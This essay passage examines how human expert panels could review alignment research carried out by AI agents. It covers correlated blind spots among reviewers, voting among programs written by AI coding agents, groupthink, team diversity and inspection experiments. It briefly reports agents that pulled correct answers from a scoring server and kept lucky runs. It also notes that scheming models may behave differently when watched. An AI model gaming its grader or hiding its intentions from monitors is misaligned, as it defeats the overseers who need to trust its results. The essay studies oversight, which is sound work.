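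One reader of the online summary, who works on verifying AI systems that act in the physical world, suggested using coverage-driven verification. Engineers list the kinds of situations that matter, then measure how many they have tested and whether the system behaved acceptably in them. This replaces one vague question about safety with many specific ones, and engineers add any kinds of situations they later find they missed. The reader acknowledged that the list can never be complete and that the technique doesn't help combine related evidence. It is also least useful when a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it, as a scheming model would.

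Each of these methods answers part of the question, but people must still decide how far the measurement applies. *Automation collapse* argues similarly that if agents invent alignment methods and people validate them by testing, people still have to do the safety assurance, which takes much the same work as for a human-written method. Automation would then save less of the experts' labour than the number of new methods suggests.

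To measure the judgements themselves, Bowkis and colleagues propose using research problems with known answers, either because a specialist can check them or because the results came out after the AI system's training data ends. People who don't know the answers would work on the problems with AI help, using various methods of review. This would show which methods improve judgement on hard questions, or at least on those that somebody has already answered.

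### What more time would not fix

Voudouris and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Security Institute, list five bottlenecks in human supervision. More time would relieve only one, limited attention and throughput.

People's judgement is also biased and depends on context, so the same reviewer might rate a result differently after reading three impressive papers than after three poor ones. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists personal assumptions, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible causes of systematic error. Another bottleneck is that values are plural and contested, so two experts can agree on what a model did but disagree on whether it should have done it.

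The last two bottlenecks are closest to the problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe. One is that people have a limited ability to reason about what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether a model would still have refused a harmful request if it had not suspected a test. The other is that people can verify only work that falls within their expertise. A group of leading specialists would have more expertise than most, but would still have to judge subjects that none of its members has mastered.

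Voudouris and colleagues say that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social side of these judgements, and they want cognitive and social scientists to help. Nobody yet knows how much of an expert's error would remain with unlimited time.

### Why steering suffers most

These problems affect steering more than the other two versions of the proposal. Experts who steer would spend most of their time on questions that Bowkis and colleagues think people judge badly, such as which research directions are worth pursuing, whether the research is broad enough and what it all implies. If agents choose a flawed metric, all later research that optimises it will share the flaw, and experts who have not read the studies are unlikely to notice.

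Experts who read only a sample of the papers may miss a rare mistake, but they will encounter any assumption that all the papers share. Ten papers could be enough to reveal it, provided the experts read them side by side and ask what would make all ten wrong. The AI checkers may not flag the assumption, because they may have learned to accept it, like the agents that wrote the papers.

Experts have the best chance of catching errors when they read the papers in full, but they can still miss a flaw in an argument they don't understand or in an assumption they all accept. Full reading also tends to focus them on one paper at a time. In the ten-study example, experts who had verified every result would do better to spend their next week testing the shared assumption than reading an eleventh paper.

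## What if the experts share the same blind spots?

A second reviewer often catches an error that the first one missed. But if reviewers tend to miss the same errors, a large group may approve the same flawed papers as one person would, and feel surer about it.

### What extra reviewers add

Suppose each reviewer finds a given error with probability q, regardless of what the others find. All n reviewers then miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Medical reviewers noticed about 30% of planted errors. At that rate, five independent reviewers would find 83% of errors between them, and ten would find 97%.

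If a share b of the errors is invisible to every reviewer, a group of n reviewers finds (1 − b)(1 − (1 − q)^n) of all errors, where q is each reviewer's chance of finding any given visible error. The table uses q = 0.3.

| Reviewers | Errors found without a blind spot | Errors found if nobody can see 20% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
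| 10 | 97% | 78% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 79.9% |

No number of reviewers can find more than 80% of the errors. Ten reviewers miss more than a fifth of them, and an eleventh would add less than one percentage point to the share found.

The group may not notice that it has a blind spot. A test with errors that the members plant themselves will mostly measure q, and comparing what different reviewers find doesn't reveal the blind spot either. Say a set of papers contains 100 errors, of which 20 are invisible to the group. Two reviewers will each find about 24, with about seven in common. A standard way to estimate the total is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap. This gives about 80, because the invisible errors don't affect the counts or the overlap.

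Real errors usually vary in how hard they are to see, which has a similar effect to some being invisible to every reviewer. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing each error in one half and a 10% chance of noticing each error in the other half. One reviewer then finds 30% of the errors on average. Five reviewers together find only 69%, and ten find 83%, which is about what five would find if every error had a 30% chance of being noticed.

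### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

Experts also give numerical judgements, such as the probability that a model is scheming, and a company might average them. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The error of the average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

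m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, 20 experts count as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about three independent ones. Even an unlimited number would count as only 1/0.3, or 3.3. If each expert is typically wrong by ten percentage points, averaging 20 independent experts reduces the typical error to 2.2 points, but averaging 20 correlated ones reduces it only to 5.8. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives the formula and calls such limits "remarkably low".

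Experts in other fields often agree closely. In *Why Are Experts Correlated*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) report an average correlation of 0.60 between the forecasts of 13 *Time* magazine staff members for how many pages it would sell. Studies of medical judgement found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79, and studies of economic modelling 0.82 to 0.96. These are correlations between forecasts, but the formula above needs the correlation between errors. Good forecasters agree partly because they are all close to the truth, so their errors are usually less correlated than their forecasts. The 13 forecasters were therefore probably worth more than the 1.6 independent experts that the formula gives for a correlation of 0.60. Even so, according to *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025), professional forecasters' errors depend on one another, so averaging more forecasters brings sharply diminishing gains.

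Experts' judgments can be correlated even if the experts never meet. They often have similar training, use similar methods and read the same reports. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert takes a weighted average of several pieces of evidence, with some random error. If two experts each rely on a different piece of evidence and make no random errors, their judgments are as strongly correlated as those two pieces of evidence. Two alignment researchers who read entirely different studies could therefore be misled in the same way if the studies share an assumption. Random error lowers the correlation, so experts who seldom agree may just be unreliable.

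### Programs that failed together

Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote on each answer. If one program makes a mistake, the others should outvote it. This works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

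Knight and Leveson had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 (including those six) were right more than 99.9% of the time.

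In 1,255 of the million tests, however, at least two programs failed together. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that this would have happened about 127 times if the failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, which suggests that the faults didn't come from bad habits students had picked up at one university.

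For example, four of the students compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in borderline cases. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson don't blame the instructions for these faults. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

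About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many people make. Review could have the same effect on a paper, so another similar expert may find little that the others missed.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little experience outside their degrees. But the most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the shared mistakes. A more important difference is that the students wrote programs, while a review group would check other people's work. People seem less likely to notice a mistake in a paper if they would have made it themselves, but Knight and Leveson didn't test this.

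In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. They tested 48 programs written with various combinations of agent software, model and programming language. At least two programs failed in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake, made by agents from different companies, was to use the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which isn't always the same circle.

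Voting still helped a lot. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times on its own, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. But voting couldn't remove mistakes that most of the group shared. If the failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed less than once.

A review group that relies on AI checkers could have the same problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with twelve models and 224 programming problems, of how much voting improves reliability. Voting among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model had written all the programs, it gave less than 30%. If three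 copies of one model check a research paper, the company should probably expect much less benefit than it would get from three independent reviewers.

### Does working closely together cause groupthink?

The students in the 1986 experiment worked separately, but members of a review group could talk one another into a mistake. In 1972 the Yale psychologist Irving Janis described how this might happen and called it groupthink. In his account, members of a close-knit group want so much to be unanimous that they stop considering the alternatives realistically. They discuss only a few options and ignore new information about the risks of the one they prefer. They also make little use of experts and have no plan in case they are wrong.

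Janis based the theory on case studies, and people soon used it to explain disasters such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to an article in The Psychologist, Janis apparently considered experiments sterile and artificial. Case studies of disasters can show how a group went wrong, but groups that decide well may want unanimity just as much. To find out whether wanting unanimity makes bad decisions more likely, researchers also need to study groups that succeeded, or create the conditions in experiments.

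Experiments have given groupthink theory limited support. *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1992) described the existing support as weak. The researchers then produced the poor decisions Janis had described by using group labels to make groups more cohesive and threatening members' self-esteem. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the historical and laboratory studies and found that there were still few of them, though the theory had been a useful source of research ideas. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) reported that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, with mixed results. Other critics question the theory's basic assumptions. *Beyond Fiasco*, a 1993 critique, keeps parts of it but moves them into a more general model of how groups solve problems.

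This is not enough evidence to treat a friendly, close-knit group as a danger in itself. A close-knit group under threat is more worrying, because Turner and colleagues found that this combination led to poor decisions. A review group could easily be in this position shortly before a release. Its members would know one another well, and rejecting the new model might mean admitting that they were wrong to approve the research behind it.

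### Do alignment researchers think alike?

Alignment researchers disagree strongly about some of the most important questions in their field. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked people attending a summit in February 2026 how likely humanity is to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The 59 respondents gave answers from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. In essays for the summit, attendees also disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some considered automated alignment research a viable strategy, while others questioned whether it differed from building superintelligence and hoping for the best.

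A reader of the results still complained of an echo chamber. The organisers had invited people partly for their outlook, given them essays by prominent people who shared it, and then presented the survey as the views of the field's leaders. The reader guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The survey's author replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and the effect was real but smaller than the reader suggested. Another reader listed five schools of thought the summit might have neglected, and an attendee thought about two and a half of them were decently represented.

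People who think the risk from AI is small have little reason to make a career of reducing it, and a comparison with AI researchers in general suggests that this selection is strong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) reports that in a much larger survey of NeurIPS authors, roughly 40% saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. At the summit, about three-quarters gave a probability of 14% or more. The comparison is inexact because the two questions differed, and the summit's covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment.

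The results of another poll, reported in *What is the alignment community thinking*, depended even more on who was on the panel. A reader pointed out that nearly half of its "core researchers" worked on animal and other nonhuman wellbeing or on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, which is far from typical of alignment research. One of the poll's organizers agreed that the panel leaned that way. In 2024, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on their demographics, personalities and opinions, partly because hardly anyone had studied the community this way.

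Researchers also train and work in overlapping circles. One of the summit's respondents wrote that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. If so, a company that recruits from several fellowships may get people who learned much the same methods. People on different sides of the debate read one another's drafts. Bowkis and colleagues, for example, thank Leike, Hubinger and Africa, among others, for reviewing or discussing their paper. This probably improved the paper, but it also means a company would have trouble finding prominent experts who hadn't already influenced one another.

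None of this shows that alignment researchers miss the same errors. Two people who put the risk of extinction at 5% and 95% might both trust the same faulty honesty test. Others might agree about the risk but notice different mistakes in a paper. The surveys measured opinions, but a review group would mainly need to know how often researchers catch errors.

### Evidence, selection and pressure

Experts may agree because they have seen convincing evidence, because a company hired people who already held the same opinion, or because they would lose something by disagreeing. These causes are hard to separate and often operate together.

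For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only some of them worked on alignment. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics were more divided. Interviewees also tended to say that their colleagues shared their views.

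A former company researcher said the difference arose because people inside the companies had watched models overcome one supposed obstacle after another. Others saw a selection effect, since academics who believe strongly in rapid progress often leave to join the companies. Sceptics thought the companies exaggerate what AI can do because they depend on investors. But academics face pressure too, and one interviewee said that people who talk about such scenarios at a university could lose their funding. Another said that colleagues might treat them as crackpots.

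These are the interviewees' own explanations, and Field and colleagues couldn't measure how much each one mattered. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, and ten of those 25 were found through recommendations and professional contacts. Still, the interviews show why agreement within one company is weak evidence, even if everyone there is honest.

How much a company can learn from experts' agreement depends on why they agree. Suppose ten experts examine a safety test independently, and each has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether it is reliable. They are then about 4,800 times more likely to all call the test reliable if it is than if it isn't ((0.7/0.3)^10). But if the company chose them because they already trusted the test, they will all call it reliable either way, and the company will learn nothing about the test from their agreement.

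A company can reduce pressure by having the experts write down their judgements privately before discussing them. If people who object in private go along with the group in the meeting, some of the agreement came from pressure. Bowkis and colleagues mention the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The researchers expect such methods to improve human judgement but not to be enough for the hardest questions. Private answers don't fix selection, because people chosen for their opinions will give the same opinions in private.

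Selection is easier to notice when people outside the company see the same evidence, as when METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. Former employees can also help. The four former company researchers in Field and colleagues' study had mixed views about the path to automation, although they had seen some of the same progress as those who stayed. But four is a small sample, and employees who doubt their company's plans may be more likely to leave.

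Financial interests can influence who becomes a reviewer and put pressure on those who do. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a reviewer who delays a release may lose money. People who think a company's products are dangerous may turn down both the shares and the job. Field and colleagues recorded what researchers said about incentives, but those accounts don't show how strongly money affects a reviewer's judgement of a particular paper.

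A company can test for shared blind spots more directly by testing reviewers the way Knight and Leveson tested programs. It could plant 40 errors in a set of papers and have ten experts review all of them separately. If each expert finds 30% of the errors and the misses are independent, all ten should miss only about one of the 40. If all ten miss the same eight, the company can look at what those eight have in common. People from outside the group should choose the errors.

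## Does a more varied team find more errors?

If all ten members of a review group miss the same eight planted errors, an eleventh member with the same training will probably miss them too. Someone who works differently might find a few. But only some differences between people affect what a reviewer notices.

### Which differences matter?

Differences in method have the most direct effect on which errors a team finds. One reviewer might rerun an experiment's code while another recalculates the statistics and a third reads the transcripts, so each sees evidence the others don't. A reviewer's field matters mainly because it is where they learned their methods and how similar work has gone wrong before. Assumptions affect which steps a reviewer thinks need checking, so reviewers who share an assumption may never question it, even if they use different methods.

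A reviewer's employer probably has less effect on what the reviewer notices than on what they dare to report and which evidence they can see. Two people who trained together and now work for rival companies may read a paper in much the same way. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two universities made the same programming mistakes.

Demographic background has the weakest link to finding errors. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, separate identity diversity, such as differences in ethnicity, gender or age, from functional diversity, or differences in how people represent and try to solve problems. They think identity diversity may lead to functional diversity, but they study only the latter. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions*,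 the psychologists Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett found that demographically mixed groups predicted barely better than demographically similar ones, and that people with similar backgrounds can think quite differently. Finding errors is a different task from predicting, though, and background could matter directly for some research, such as a test of how a model treats speakers of different dialects.

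### Can a varied team beat the best individuals?

Hong and Page imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants to hire a team for a hard problem. They describe conditions under which a team picked at random does better than a team of the same size made up of the highest scorers.

In their model, each problem solver starts from some solution and tries to improve it. The model has four main conditions:

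- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Hong and Page modeled teams whose members work on the same solution until none of them can improve it. They proved that, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, for which a team of N₁ solvers picked at random outperforms a team of the N₁ best out of N.

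*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how this can happen. The example has three solvers and four solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. The table shows where each solver or team ends up from each starting point.

| Team | From A | From B | From C | From D | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | B | B | D | D | 75 |
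| Solver 2 | A | C | C | D | 68.75 |
| Solver 3 | B | B | C | D | 68.75 |
| Two copies of solver 1 | B | B | D | D | 75 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | C | C | C | D | 81.25 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | D | D | D | D | 100 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but a second copy of it adds nothing because both get stuck at B. Solver 2 can move from B to C, and solver 1 can then go on to D. Even the two weaker solvers score higher together than solver 1 does. (Romaniega writes that no group without solver 1 can outperform it, but the averages show otherwise.)

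Hong and Page also ran a simulation. They placed 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three jump lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the solutions at those distances ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its jumps led higher. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best of the 1,320 possible solvers averaged 92.56, and teams of ten random ones averaged 94.53. The best solvers tended to have the same jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

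### Thompson's objections

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it and trivial once corrected. Hong and Page's formal version of the third condition requires that, for every solution except the best, some solver moves to a different solution, but not necessarily a better one. Thompson gave a counterexample in which two solutions have the same value, so solvers can move back and forth between them without progress. To rule this out, the theorem needs a further condition that no two solutions have equal value.

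The charge that the theorem is trivial is more serious. Thompson illustrates it with six solvers, picked by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, so the random team of fifty can always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will pick the best solver far more than fifty times, so the "fifty best" are all copies of that solver, which sometimes gets stuck. The theorem therefore compares a team that includes every solver with a team of fifty copies of one. An organisation that hired fifty excellent people would get fifty different people, who could divide the work.

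Hong and Page had acknowledged in their paper that the identical copies result from simplifying the mathematics. In a more general version, they write, the best solvers are merely similar. But the theorem still doesn't show how similar the best twenty of 1,000 real applicants would be, which an employer would need to know.

Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result, but disagreed about the reason. Hong and Page had measured how different two solvers were by comparing their jumps position by position. Teams that Thompson built to be as diverse as possible by this measure did worse than a typical random team. Thompson concluded that the random teams had done well because of randomness, which often improves computer algorithms, and that diversity had played no part.

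This conclusion depends on a poor measure of diversity, which counts a solver with the jumps 1, 2, 3 and another with 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they have the same three jumps. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, instead chose teams whose members had as many different jumps as possible between them, and these teams clearly beat the random ones. In other replies to Thompson, which the paper summarises, Page argued that the missing condition was easy to add, and the economist Daniel Kuehn argued that the remaining objections do little to undermine how political theorists use the result. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, similarly argues that critics were too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

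Thompson is right that the theorem is no reason to hire at random. The simulation is more useful because it suggests that the random teams won by trying every possible jump. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that in nearly half of the cases, the ten random solvers together had all twelve jumps. A company can deliberately build an equivalent review group by choosing members who together make every useful kind of check.

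### When expertise carries over

In Hong and Page's simulation, neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, so the jumps that work well on one problem are no better than others on the next. Grim and colleagues think the "best" solvers were merely lucky, because an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind.

To model this, they gave random values only to some of the positions and drew straight lines between them, so that the values rose and fell gradually. The farther apart those positions were on average, the smoother the problem. On the original problems, nine randomly chosen solvers had beaten the nine best in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. Once the average gap exceeded about four positions, the best solvers won instead, and solvers who did well on one problem also tended to do well on another. The teams' scores differed only slightly in both cases. With an average gap of six,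 for example, the best team scored 0.760 and the random team 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experts on smoother problems had a lot in common. With a gap of six, over 99% of them could take a single step, which is useful for climbing, and nearly all could jump twelve places, which gets them across a valley. But when Grim and colleagues allowed much longer jumps, random teams outperformed expert teams again. This happened roughly when the longest jump was at least three times the average gap. A longer version of the paper, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, also reports an advantage for teams that mix experts with random solvers, especially when all members work on the problem at the same time.

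Reijula and Kuorikoski added to the original problem a hidden staircase that solvers could climb if they had the right jumps. Small teams of the best solvers generally did better than small random teams, but random teams caught up once teams had more than about ten members. Random teams also did better when the staircase took many different jumps to climb.

Reviewing research seems closer to the smoother problems, because many skills are useful for many papers. For example, anyone who reviews experiments should be able to tell whether test questions have leaked into the training data. A group should therefore start with people who are good at such checks. Once it has several of them, it gains more from adding people who can do other checks. The models cannot be used to predict when real reviewers reach that point, and their solvers look for better solutions rather than errors in someone else's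 work.

### Several teams, one document

Software engineers have measured error detection directly. Before building a large program, they write a requirements document describing what it has to do, and a mistake there can be expensive to fix later. *N-Fold Inspection* (Martin and Tsai, 1990) proposed having several teams inspect the same document independently and then combining their findings.

*The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, by Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, describes Martin and Tsai's pilot study. Teams of three final-year computer engineering students inspected a 22-page document that described a railway traffic control system and contained 99 planted faults. Each team had six hours, and the total number of faults found rose as more teams were added.

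*An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992) compared the faults found by single teams with those found by nine teams together. According to Kantorowitz and colleagues, one team found 35.1% of the faults on average, and all nine together found 77.8%. If the teams had missed faults independently, nine would have found 98%, so the teams tended to miss the same faults. The improvement also took much more labour, since nine teams spent 162 hours to find 2.2 times as many faults as one team found in 18.

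Kantorowitz and colleagues ran their own experiments with shorter documents, one about a costume shop and the other about a missile launcher. Again every team had three students.

| Document and inspectors | Faults found by one team | Faults found by several teams |
|---|---|---|
| Railway control, final-year students | 35.1% | 77.8% (nine teams) |
| Costume shop, final-year students | 38.9% | 83.3% (seven teams) |
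| Missile launcher, final-year students | 36% | 76.4% (eight teams) |
| Missile launcher, first-year students | 20.1% | 58.8% (seven teams) |

In one of the costume-shop experiments, none of the 18 faults was found by all seven teams, and three were missed by every team. Allowing 40 minutes instead of 20 made hardly any difference. The students had apparently found what they could, though a two-page document leaves less to find on a second reading than a complicated research paper would.

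Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that an unlimited number of teams would find about 80% of the faults if the teams were final-year students, and 60% if they were first-years. By this estimate, a company can't make up for a lack of expertise by hiring more people with the same gaps. But seven first-year teams found more faults than one final-year team, so weaker reviewers can still help.

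These experiments are better evidence for independent reading than for variety. The students in each experiment had similar training and instructions, and their teams still found different faults. None of the experiments compared teams of similar people with deliberately varied teams.

### Giving each reader a different job

A company can also have its existing reviewers use different methods from one another. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested this with 48 graduate students in sixteen teams of three. Each team inspected two documents. Some students used no particular method, and others used a checklist covering many kinds of faults. The rest received scenarios, which are step-by-step instructions for finding one class of fault. Each member of a team had a different scenario, so one might look for inconsistent data types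 and another for missing functions.

Teams with scenarios found more faults than the other teams. Their members were better at finding the faults their own scenario covered and no worse at finding the rest. The checklist was no better than having no method. In a later experiment, Porter and Votta got much the same results with professional developers. But when Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio repeated the original experiment in Italy in 1997, they found no measurable advantage from scenarios. Giving members different instructions is therefore a promising and inexpensive way to vary a team's methods, but a company should test its own instructions before relying on them.

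Scenarios also require someone to know which kinds of faults to look for. For example, someone has to realise that file names can reveal the purpose of a test before a scenario can include a useful check for it.

### What happens in the meeting?

After reading alone, inspectors usually meet to combine their findings. Porter and colleagues counted the faults that a team first noticed in its meeting, and the faults that a member had found beforehand but were missing from the team's final list. These gains and losses were roughly equal, so meetings did not raise the detection rate. The Italian replication had the same result on this point.

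Discussion seems to help people notice some errors but leave others unreported. A member might forget to mention a fault, or give up a correct objection because a colleague answers confidently. This can happen in a friendly group without the pressure that Janis called groupthink. Kantorowitz and colleagues add that in large meetings a few people are active and the rest mostly passive.

Meetings can remove false alarms, a benefit that detection rates don't measure. An outsider may object to something that specialists have good reason to accept, and a short conversation can settle it. Otherwise, the agents or their supervisors might spend days answering a mistaken objection.

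The order of work also matters in some of the simulations. Hong and Page reported that it made no difference whether solvers took turns or worked simultaneously, but Grim and colleagues found that it did on smoother problems. Varied teams did considerably better when everyone searched from the same starting point and the team adopted the best result than when each solver continued from where the last had stopped. A reviewer who first hears a colleague's opinion of a paper is a little like a solver continuing from someone else's solution.

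### Whom should a review group add?

None of these experiments involved alignment researchers, so applying them to a review group is an inference. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the group would have to weigh up. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 errors, of which 20 concern security. Each alignment expert notices half of the 80 other errors but none of the 20. A security researcher notices only a tenth of the 80 but 60% of the 20. The security researcher alone would find 20 errors, half as many as an alignment expert. If reviewers miss errors independently, the next person to join would add the following:

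| Alignment experts already in the group | New errors found by another alignment expert | New errors found by the security researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 12.3 |

With these numbers, the company should choose two alignment experts first and then the security researcher. It can't see this from individual test scores, because another alignment expert would always score higher. It has to check which errors the current members miss and who finds them.

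A statistician is probably the most useful person to add first when agents optimise a score. In Anthropic's April experiment, agents tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. A statistician would routinely ask how many attempts the agents made and whether the result holds up in a fresh run. Alignment researchers also know about this problem, but they may be more interested in what the method does than in how the agents selected it.

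A security researcher would be more useful where agents can interact with the system that grades them. Some agents in the same experiment extracted correct answers from the scoring server. This resembles an attack on a computer system, so a security researcher would have a good chance of thinking of it before the experiment starts. But neither specialist is especially likely to question whether an honesty test measures honesty.

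The group could add a committed sceptic, someone who really doubts an assumption the others accept. In the ten-study example, the sceptic might insist on testing the shared assumption. A sceptic would be most valuable for the overall safety assessment.

All three additions have drawbacks. Newcomers have to learn enough about alignment research to follow a paper, and the others have to spend time explaining it and answering mistaken objections. Hong and Page leave these drawbacks out of their model and assume that no team member ever makes a solution worse. A persuasive newcomer would make one worse by talking the group out of a correct objection. Hong and Page suggest that firms could limit the problem by hiring people who see a problem in similar ways but search for solutions differently. A statistician who has already worked on machine-learning experiments would fit this description better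 than one who has only worked on clinical trials, though the clinical-trials statistician might notice more that is new to the group.

A sceptic is harder to judge, because someone who objects to everything will sometimes be right. Colleagues will also soon stop listening to someone like that. The group could ask the sceptic to name a result that would settle each objection. If no result could settle an objection, it may still be correct, but the group can't use it to choose the next experiment.

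New members should read the work and write down possible errors before hearing the others' views. Otherwise the company may hire someone for a different point of view and lose it in the first meeting, especially if only the newcomer understands the objection being raised. The group could keep every private list and require a written reason for dropping an item. Planting errors in some of the papers would also let the group count how many real errors each meeting adds to the lists and how many it removes. If the meetings remove as many as they add, one person could merge the lists and call a meeting only to settle disputed items.

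## How can researchers with reliable judgement be identified?

A company setting up a review group has to choose its members before it can see how their decisions turn out. Most organisations would choose by reputation, experience and an interview. Psychologists have studied when experts' judgement deserves trust, and professionals who combine expert forecasts have developed ways to test it.

### When does experience produce good judgement?

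Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the expert must work in an environment regular enough to offer reliable clues, and must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. The two psychologists mostly agreed, although they had expected not to. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions quickly.

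Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, because events are too complex to predict that far ahead. Experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had an intuition that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

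Some alignment research meets the two conditions fairly well. In Anthropic's August experiment, training a small model took about half an hour, so a researcher could predict which method would score best and check the prediction the same day, hundreds of times a year. Researchers also eventually learn whether a method that works on small models carries over to a production model, but in far fewer cases.

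Judging whether a capable model is scheming is closer to the physician's situation. If a reviewer approves a model and it behaves well for months, the reviewer will feel vindicated, even though a scheming model could have behaved just as well. Reviewers also learn little from their rejections, because usually nobody checks whether the rejected work was sound.

The same person can therefore have good judgement about training methods and poor judgement about scheming. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is typical of experts. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A company needs to find out which subjects each candidate judges reliably.

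### Reputation, seniority and confidence

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested reputation with 123 experts at six workshops on subjects such as public health and weed ecology. The participants privately rated how well they and the others would do on factual questions from their field. They agreed closely about who the best experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, although in some workshops most participants knew one another only from introductions of about a minute.

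These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. On the first set of answers, the more highly rated experts did better in four workshops and worse in two, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Each workshop had at most 25 people and ten questions, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. After the participants had discussed the questions and answered again, the group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as its most highly rated member's. A company would probably do better to average its experts' answers than to defer to the most eminent expert.

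Seniority did not predict accuracy in economics either. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to forecast how 15 kinds of incentive would affect people's effort at a task. Accuracy did not correlate with citations, academic rank, field or experience with similar experiments. The academics made better forecasts than non-experts overall, but were no better at ranking the incentives from best to worst, which is closer to what reviewers do when they choose between methods.

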